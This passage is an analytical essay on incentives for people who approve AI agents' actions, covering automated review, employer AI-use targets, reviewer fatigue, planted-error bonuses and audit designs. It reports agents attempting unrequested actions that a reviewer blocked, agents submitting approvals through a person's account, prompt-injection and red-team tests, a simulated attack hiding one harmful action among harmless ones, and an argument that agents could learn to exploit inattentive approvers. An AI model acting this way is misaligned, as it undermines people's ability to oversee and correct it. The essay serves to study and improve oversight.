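Vendors present fewer interruptions as a benefit. Vorwerck (2026), in the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. That figure would be the same whether the removed prompts were pointless or would have led a careful user to stop something harmful.

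But a refusal by software can count as a success. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of session records since mid-May 2026 included an action that the automated reviewer had blocked. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The evidence is weak because the reviewer could have blocked harmless actions, and a block rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct.

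Companies can also record prevented accidents. Anthropic describes three actions that automated review blocked inside the company. In one, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it was about to shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. A company could investigate its employees' refusals in the same way and credit employees for the good ones, so the second premise describes a common but avoidable practice.

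The third premise applies to some approvers more than others. A user who answers prompts from their own agent gains only fewer distractions when the vendor's interruption count falls, so the count is more likely to affect when the vendor prompts than how the user answers. A developer who reviews colleagues' code is more exposed if managers track how much the team merges, because each refusal lowers a count that could affect the developer's own appraisal.

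### The reported 25% gain

Anthropic reports that, among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of automated review "ship about 25% more" pull requests. It does not explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between the users.

Automated review was opt-in at the time, and the people who used agents most had the most approval prompts to avoid. Suppose heavy users ship 10 pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If 75% of the people with automated review were heavy users, compared with 40% of everyone else, the averages would be 8.75 and 7, a 25% difference even though the mode had no effect.

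Automated review probably increases output somewhat, since an agent waiting for an answer gets nothing done. Anthropic could measure the effect by switching the default for randomly chosen customers first. It would also need to track how many of the extra pull requests people later reversed or repaired, and how much time colleagues spent reviewing them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs because they use its models more and many business customers pay by usage. It also chose the customers whose accounts it published, and all the accounts are favourable. At the self-driving company Nuro, engineer Kai Zhou typically runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made automated review the default for all 550 employees.

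These customers still check some actions themselves. Zhou reads each review that Claude writes on his behalf of a colleague's pull request before it goes out. Garner's platform engineering manager set automated review not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, approves each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

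These engineers value speed, but they kept the checks where a mistake would embarrass them or do serious damage. The earlier models of checking would predict this for people with something at stake, and it counts against the idea that valuing speed always reduces scrutiny. But these engineers are experienced and the vendor picked them as examples, so they may not be typical.

Anthropic also measured safety, reporting overall catch rates and how the errors of its paid testers and its automated reviewer overlapped. The reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had let through. For those commands, removing the testers would have barely reduced protection. The AI safety company Apollo Research also attacked the reviewer with made-up cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

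The safety results are good evidence that vendors measure more than friction, since a vendor interested only in speed could have promoted the mode with no checks, which many of its users had already chosen. But the results do not show that catch rates guide everyday product decisions. Anthropic can count interruptions in every session, whereas the catch rates came from a special study.

### Employers' targets for using AI

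Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). A target like this has little direct effect on approvals, because a developer who starts an agent once a week and refuses most of its proposals still meets the target.

Other reported targets put more pressure on approvers. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, summarises a Business Insider report that Amazon's retail division tracks how many times per engineer each week code is released to live systems, across more than 2,100 teams. The division expected at least 25 of those teams to increase their output tenfold during the year. Anyone who delays a release on such a team slows growth in a number that senior managers watch.

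In a memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the company's engineering leaders call counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets could do harm. A target for the number of reviews would be a throughput target for approvers.

The memo defends the counts by saying that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. That may be true on average, but a correlation measured before people tried to raise a number can weaken once they do. The memo also tells engineers to document why if AI tools don't help with their work, and says this should be seen as a finding rather than a failing. If managers follow this advice and treat a well-argued refusal to use AI as good judgement, it could protect engineers from some of the pressure.

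An internal Amazon leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development tool, and some gave agents pointless tasks to raise their rank. This practice is known as tokenmaxxing, after tokens, the units of text that AI models process. 404 Media reported that one employee cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been an official tool.

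Amazon has also reportedly made AI use part of staff evaluations. The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* cites a report by The Information that managers use a system called Clarity to see how often employees use AI tools. The Amazon memo does not specify whether its own metrics count in formal reviews.

Other companies have adopted similar policies:

- Shopify announced in April 2025 that managers who wanted to hire someone first had to prove that AI couldn't do the job better, according to Fortune (2025).
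- Microsoft executive Julia Liuson told managers that AI use should be "an important criterion" in evaluating staff, as The Asia Business Daily reported.
- Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). An employee also built a leaderboard of token use that covered more than 85,000 staff, but it closed two days after the press reported on it.

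By late 2026, some employers were reconsidering their push for staff to use AI more. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributed the change to rising costs. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). That could reduce the pressure to hurry, although much depends on what Mimecast rewards instead.

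The best evidence on usage targets comes from a Chinese medical-device company. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the company's requirement that about 5,000 employees send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. About 31% of all queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

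The company then lowered the target to 100. Its branches adopted the change at different times, which let the researchers compare them. Monthly queries fell by 30%, and repeated or irrelevant queries made up about 90% of the drop. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. That increase is surprisingly large, since the average employee sent only 29 fewer queries a month, which would save about an hour at two minutes each. Some other difference between the branches may have contributed, although their sales had followed similar trends before the change.

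The study shows how people game a usage target, but not how the target affects their scrutiny of approval requests, because the assistant answered questions and did not ask for approval. Someone who runs an agent only to raise a token count probably has little interest in reading its permission requests, but nobody seems to have tested this. The target also did some good. Only 15% of employees had tried the assistant before the target, and another 31% tried it in the following month.

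Surveys of executives add little. *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports on a survey of 518 American executives for Zapier, which sells software for approving AI actions. Of those whose companies had suffered harm from unreviewed AI, 49% thought their workplace oversaw AI too much, compared with 9% of the others. Executives may see checks as friction even after an accident, or, as Gillespie points out, companies that watch AI closely may notice more harm. The survey did not measure how well anyone checked. Gillespie also claims that companies that require human approval for every feasible action get no better output than those that check only high-stakes work, but the article gives no data on output.

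### The load on people who review agents' code

When agents run unattended for longer, much of the checking moves to the end of the job, when someone has to review the pull request. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

Much of the data on the effects comes from companies that sell software for measuring developers' work. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers and compares the periods when each organisation used AI least and most:

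| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Large projects completed per developer | +66% |
| Size of pull requests | +51% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

More code is being merged without review while bugs increase, which is worrying, but the exact figures need caution. If incidents per month rose by 58% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros also reports that teams produced more. Faros may have calculated the figures for different groups of companies. AI use also generally grew over those two years, so other changes during that period could have affected the results.

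Time in review includes the hours a pull request spends waiting, so a longer time does not mean anyone read it more carefully. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 58% of the merged pull requests by agents in its sample were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of the fastest merges may have followed a careful check inside the agent's own session, which would not be recorded on the pull request.

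Reviewers may also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects over the seven months to July 2025. Approvals rose from 30% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 37% in the second. By the end, reviewers wrote about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines of code, although their median response time had risen from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approval of human developers' pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

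Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging trend. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a team could review more of its agents' pull requests but examine each one less closely.

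The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues used, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code. If not, it gets less.

A count of human reviews can include approvals that an agent decided to give. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied his own financial technology startup, where agents worked through employees' GitHub accounts. After the company began enforcing a rule that someone other than a change's author must approve it, 71 of 263 merges rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by him. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to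 the agents, but he kept no record of which.

AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that open-source maintainers handled more pull requests after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Faster reviews may have encouraged people and bots to submit more.

Evidence on defects that get past review is mixed. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people. Projects later reversed 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human developers. But quality varied between vendors, people may have given Codex easier tasks, and projects reverse only the mistakes that somebody notices. Google's research programme on software teams offers one explanation for the differences between companies, reporting that more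 code leads to less stable software when a team lacks strong automated tests and other controls (Google Cloud, 2025).

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agent design rewards weak oversight, and that training could make the problem worse. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and how much work they complete, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. People who rely on agents gradually lose some of the skill and attention that oversight requires, so they approve requests more readily. If a developer then treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent learns to produce whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Such summaries and plans make the next request even easier to approve without scrutiny.

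Developers can produce this result without anyone intending it, just by rewarding approval instead of the correct, well-examined action they want. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Here the system would score well by exploiting the approver's inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred AI models that flattered them, and others in which people mistook fluent writing for accuracy. But they present the full loop as a possibility, and they do not show that any vendor trains its agents on careless approvals. Anthropic treated its 97% approval rate as a sign of a problem, not as proof that users were happy with the agent's actions. But it responded by removing most of the prompts, which fits the broader complaint in Mitchell and colleagues' title that agents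 push people out of the loop.

A vendor could test for the loop by planting the same errors in requests written by successive versions of its agent. If approvers missed more of the errors when a newer version had written the explanation, the agent would be getting better at winning approval for bad requests.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The fall in unreviewed pull requests since mid-2025 suggests that teams can adapt to some extent, but it does not show that their reviews are good.

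Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help, but point out that explanations can mislead and that tired people may not read them. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the full log caught more of the bad requests but still approved about a third of them.

The last objection is that better-trained AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that this has already happened for code, and that requiring people to inspect routine changes is no longer worth the effort. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI systems to be that reliable, and that people's ratings are a poor guide for training because people tend to prefer confident, agreeable answers.

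The objection is stronger for routine commands than for agents' work as a whole. An automated reviewer that detects dangerous commands better than people do may still miss a harmless-looking change that the customer did not want. The published tests do not compare how well people and automated reviewers judge what the customer wanted.

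## Arrangements that reward scrutiny

Vendors and employers usually track figures that don't credit an approver for stopping a bad request. An employer can plant requests it knows are bad and credit approvers who stop them. It can also change who pays the approver, send the approver fewer requests, or have software handle the routine ones. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from other jobs or from simulations.

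### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues, who proved that pay based only on correct results must grow without limit as an AI improves, propose seeded errors as the way out. The company picks a share *ρ* of cases at random and makes the AI's output wrong in each. Workers know the share but not which cases it covers. They earn a bonus *b* for each seeded error they correct and nothing extra for other cases. A worker who cares only about average pay adds effort until

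*ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The AI's own error probability does not appear in this condition, because the company now decides how often effort is rewarded. With the earlier formulas, where detection equals effort and effort costs *e*²/2, the condition becomes *e* = *ρb*.

If 2% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus for catching one is 25 units, the worker's effort is 0.5, so they catch half of all errors, real and planted. They earn an average of 0.25 units per case, of which 0.125 makes up for the effort. At $4 a unit, as in the earlier example, the company pays $100 for each planted error caught, which averages $1 per case.

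| AI's error probability | Pay per real error caught, rewarding correct outputs | Pay per real error caught, rewarding seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | about 5 |
| 0.01 | 9,950 | about 50 |
| 0.001 | 999,500 | about 500 |

Catching each real error still costs more as real errors become rarer. If a missed error costs the company $50,000, this scheme stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one case in 25,000 contains a real error, even before counting the cost of creating the seeded errors.

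To suit approvers, the scheme would need a penalty for refusing good requests. Yin and colleagues' workers correct outputs, whereas an approver could collect every bonus by refusing everything. In the example, that would earn 0.5 per case for no effort. To make honest checking pay better, the company would have to deduct about 0.4, or $1.60, for each good request refused. It could find these mistakes by rereading every refusal, since there should be few refusals.

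Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers. In one simulation, workers responded to the bonus 25% to 75% as strongly as the company expected, but the scheme still beat methods that ignored incentives. Real approvers might respond in ways the model leaves out, for example by learning to recognise the seeds.

Airports have long tested their screeners by adding stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.2 million of these tests, on 728 screeners at a European airport, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

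That is good evidence that seeded errors can identify careful checkers, but not that the seeds made anyone more careful, because every screener saw them. Seeding might well make checkers more careful even without a bonus, since people miss more targets when targets are rare and seeding makes them less rare.

The planted images were also easier to catch than the real items, so a catch rate measured with planted items may overstate how often checkers catch real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for badly placed images instead of weapons. Similarly, payment reviewers could learn to spot planted invoices by their round totals if every planted invoice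 had one.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes as seeded tests because they look natural. In their model, an approver's effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking request is a test. If recognisable seeds lowered that belief from 2% to 1.6%, effort in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If approvers could recognise every seed at a glance, they would have no reason to examine anything else. However, a good agent leaves few past mistakes to reuse, and staff may remember them.

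A handful of seeds gives little information about an individual approver. At the European airport, separating stronger from weaker screeners even approximately took roughly 100 seeds per screener. Reaching the reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend for decisions such as compulsory retraining took an average of 214. If 2% of cases were seeds, an approver would have to decide about 10,700 cases to see that many. An approver who catches 90% of bad requests has an 88% chance of missing at least one seed in 20, so punishing a single miss would mostly punish approvers for bad luck.

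Seeding cases would also cause resentment, because staff may see them as traps, especially if managers use them to look for culprits. None of these studies measured resentment, but Yin and colleagues call for fair wages and transparent policies. An employer could tell staff how many cases are seeded and how it uses the results, and could pay for catches without penalising misses.

A more serious risk of planting errors in a live system is that a planted payment could go out if someone approves it. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text its testers saw. A company would likewise need to separate what approvers see from what the system executes. It should also reveal each test as soon as the approver answers, before they report a fraud or freeze a supplier's account. But Buser and colleagues warn that such feedback can backfire, because screeners may assume a bag is safe once they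 learn it contains no planted image. Similarly, an approver who has just refused a suspicious payment could take "this was not a test" as a sign that the payment is safe.

### Bonuses for independent decisions

Another approach is to pay people for working out an answer themselves. In the image experiment by Holstein and colleagues, three groups of 60 people had five minutes to label up to 30 images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or choose their own.

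| Pay | Accepted the AI's label | Accuracy | Chose to label the image but gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for correctly labelling any image themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| 3p, plus 6p for correctly labelling an image themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's label, but many then gave the same label themselves. Some of them probably agreed with it after looking. Others admitted taking the longer route just to collect the bonus.

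The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain from the targeted bonus was statistically significant. But the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be far too small to detect with 60 people in each group. People on the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, finishing 23.6 images on average compared with 25.4 on ordinary pay, and reported a greater mental load.

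Paying approvers a bonus for departing from the agent's proposal would reward needless refusals. A payments reviewer could instead calculate the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure, and earn a bonus if the reviewer's answer was correct. This would be harder to fake than clicking "approve", but it works only when the answer can be determined in advance, which is rarely possible for a shell command. Targeting the bonus at likely errors also requires the agent to be less confident when it is wrong, and an agent that has followed planted instructions may be fully confident.

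### Changing who pays the checker

A checker who finds a problem may still have good reason to keep quiet about it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories and made four changes:

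- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Other factories reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

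Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

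The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. They had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The higher fee probably mattered too, because the old one often did not cover the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors had presumably skipped them. An employer that allows two minutes for a ten-minute check gives approvers a similar reason to skip it.

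A developer who picks a friendly colleague to review an agent's code is in much the same position as those factories, and so is a department that appraises the person who approves its agents' spending. A company could assign reviewers at random from among people who know the code or the suppliers, and have someone outside the team judge the reviewers' work.

Rechecking a random sample of approvals would work less well for agents than rechecking pollution readings did in Gujarat, where more than 40% of readings exceeded the legal limits and a few repeat measurements could expose a dishonest auditor. When bad requests are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so deliberately planting errors would provide many more cases to judge the approver by.

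### Fewer and weightier requests

A company can also make checking more worthwhile by asking for it less often. AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead but notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. An automated filter first removes requests that break the company's policies, so people see mostly the ambiguous ones.

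If the sorting works, each request an approver sees is more likely to be bad, and the approver has more time to examine it. AWS gives no figures on whether approvers then catch more bad requests. The best-known figures come from a simulation. Turan had an AI model score the risk of 125 coding actions and sent those above a threshold to the simulated approver described earlier.

| Reviews before the simulated approver tires | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the approver sees everything |
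|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results depend on the fatigue Turan assumed. The best share is also no guide for a real company, because Turan labelled about two-thirds of the test actions as needing approval or blocking. Yan's short experiment with real people found no gain from fewer prompts.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action behind a stream of harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the approver saw 88% of routine actions, and never if the approver saw 26%. With more than about 100, it began to succeed even when the approver saw 26%. These results again depend on the assumed fatigue, but they are a good reason to limit how many requests an agent can send one person.

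Approving a plan combines many small decisions into one that is worth making carefully. Suppose a plan has 40 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. If checking a single action costs the approver $2 and catches half of bad actions, they need $4,000 at stake to break even. The whole plan has about a 4% chance of containing a bad action. If reading it costs $10 of effort and also catches half of the problems, the approver needs only about $510 at stake.

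But the agent writes its plan before it starts work. In the report.csv example, the plan would have looked harmless because the agent read the planted instructions later. Approving plans therefore works best when software also checks that each action stays within the plan.

Tiers have a similar weakness, because the email to the auditor might look like a routine message to an approved recipient. People who want their agents to run without interruption also have a reason to classify actions as low-risk, so someone else should set the tiers.

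### Who examines the automated reviewer

Automated review takes the person out of most decisions. Under the default that Anthropic introduced for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, a second AI model checks the agent's actions. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

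These remaining prompts are probably more likely to be bad than ordinary ones, so the user has more reason to read them. But they arrive when the agent is stuck and the user wants it moving again.

The vendor has a strong reason to examine the automated reviewer, since a publicised disaster would hurt its business. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against Apollo Research's first attacks, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. An update can therefore introduce new failures while fixing others, so each update needs a fresh test.

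Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make an agent do harm. No attack succeeded with automated review switched on. But even without review, fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist attacks than that the reviewer stops them.

A vendor that chooses its own testers has the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat factory that chose its own auditor. Large customers could avoid this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else pick the tester.

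The customer's administrators have weaker reasons to examine the settings. They can choose the default for the whole organisation, switch automated review off or add actions that it must never allow. They hear about every needless block, but may hear nothing about a rule that is too loose until it causes harm. After every change, a company could test the automated reviewer with planted requests in a copy of its systems, where errors would do no real damage. Repeated tests can tire or annoy human approvers, but this reviewer is software, so thousands of tests would be practical. Someone outside the teams that want speed should be accountable for the results.

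People still review the finished work, but a pull request shows only the code changes, not the agent's other actions, such as sending a file to the wrong place. A reviewer may also look less closely after hearing that software has already checked the work.

Repeating the software's checks would be a poor use of approvers' time. If one action in 1,000 is bad and the software catches 89% of the bad ones, only about one in 9,000 of the remaining actions is bad, and almost no approver has enough at stake to look for it. Approvers have more reason to judge whether the work is what the customer wanted, because mistakes of that kind are common. They also have good reason to check the few actions that could do great damage.

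### A design for a team that approves payments

Suppose a company's agents propose 20,000 supplier payments a month, of which 20 are bad. Some have the wrong amount, some pay an invoice twice and some go to a fraudster's bank account.

Payments under $1,000 go out automatically if the supplier is established, its bank details have not changed, and the order and invoice match. The software totals each supplier's payments for the month, so an agent cannot avoid the limit by splitting a bill. If 18,000 payments qualify and four of them are bad, the remaining 2,000 contain 16 bad ones, or one in 125.

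Five reviewers decide about 400 of these cases each, or 20 a day, which leaves roughly 20 minutes for each. They report to the company's financial controller, who has no stake in any department's spending, and the software assigns their cases at random. They see the order, the invoice and any change of bank details as well as the agent's summary.

Each month, the company's internal auditors plant 100 test payments, about 5% of what the reviewers see, and base them on past mistakes where possible. The test payments exist only in the approval software, which cannot send them to the bank. Once the reviewer has answered, the screen reveals that the payment was a test.

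If a reviewer values the effort of a full check at $2, the formula sets the bonus for an 80% catch rate at $64 per planted payment caught, or about $5,100 a month for the team. Many people check partly out of pride, so the company could start at $20 and raise the bonus only if the catch rate stays too low. If the team would otherwise catch only 13.6% of bad payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, an 80% catch rate would stop about 11 more a month. Even the full bonus would then pay for itself if the average bad payment cost the company more than about $480.

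| Measure | Target | Response if the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted payments refused | At least 80% over a quarter | Find out which kinds reviewers miss, then improve the screen, allow more time or raise the bonus |
| Good payments refused | No more than 5% | Review the reasons and retrain if necessary |
| Cases answered within one working day | 95% | Add reviewers or send them fewer low-risk cases |
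| Cases decided per reviewer | None | – |

Refusing should take no more work than approving. Reviewers choose a reason from a short list for either decision, and an approval must name the document they checked. A second reviewer then examines each refused payment without seeing the first reviewer's reason. Departments have less reason to pressure the reviewer because they take complaints to the controller and a central budget covers any late fees. Mistaken refusals do not count against a reviewer unless the reviewer refuses more than 5% of good payments in a month. The reviewer then loses that month's bonus, so no one can earn bonuses by refusing everything.

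The 300 planted payments in a quarter would measure the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer would see only 60 of them, so the company should not use the results in decisions about individuals until each reviewer has seen at least 214, which would take about 11 months. The auditors should also arrange an occasional covert test, such as a realistic fake invoice sent through the normal supplier channel, with someone at the bank ready to stop the payment.

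Rereading a few hundred of the automatic payments would rarely turn up one of the four bad ones, so the auditors also run planted payments through the rules. Nobody can raise the $1,000 limit without the controller's consent.

No company appears to have published a test of this combination. A company could find out whether the bonus is worth its cost by paying it only in randomly chosen months, announcing each month's terms in advance, and keeping the number and difficulty of planted payments constant.
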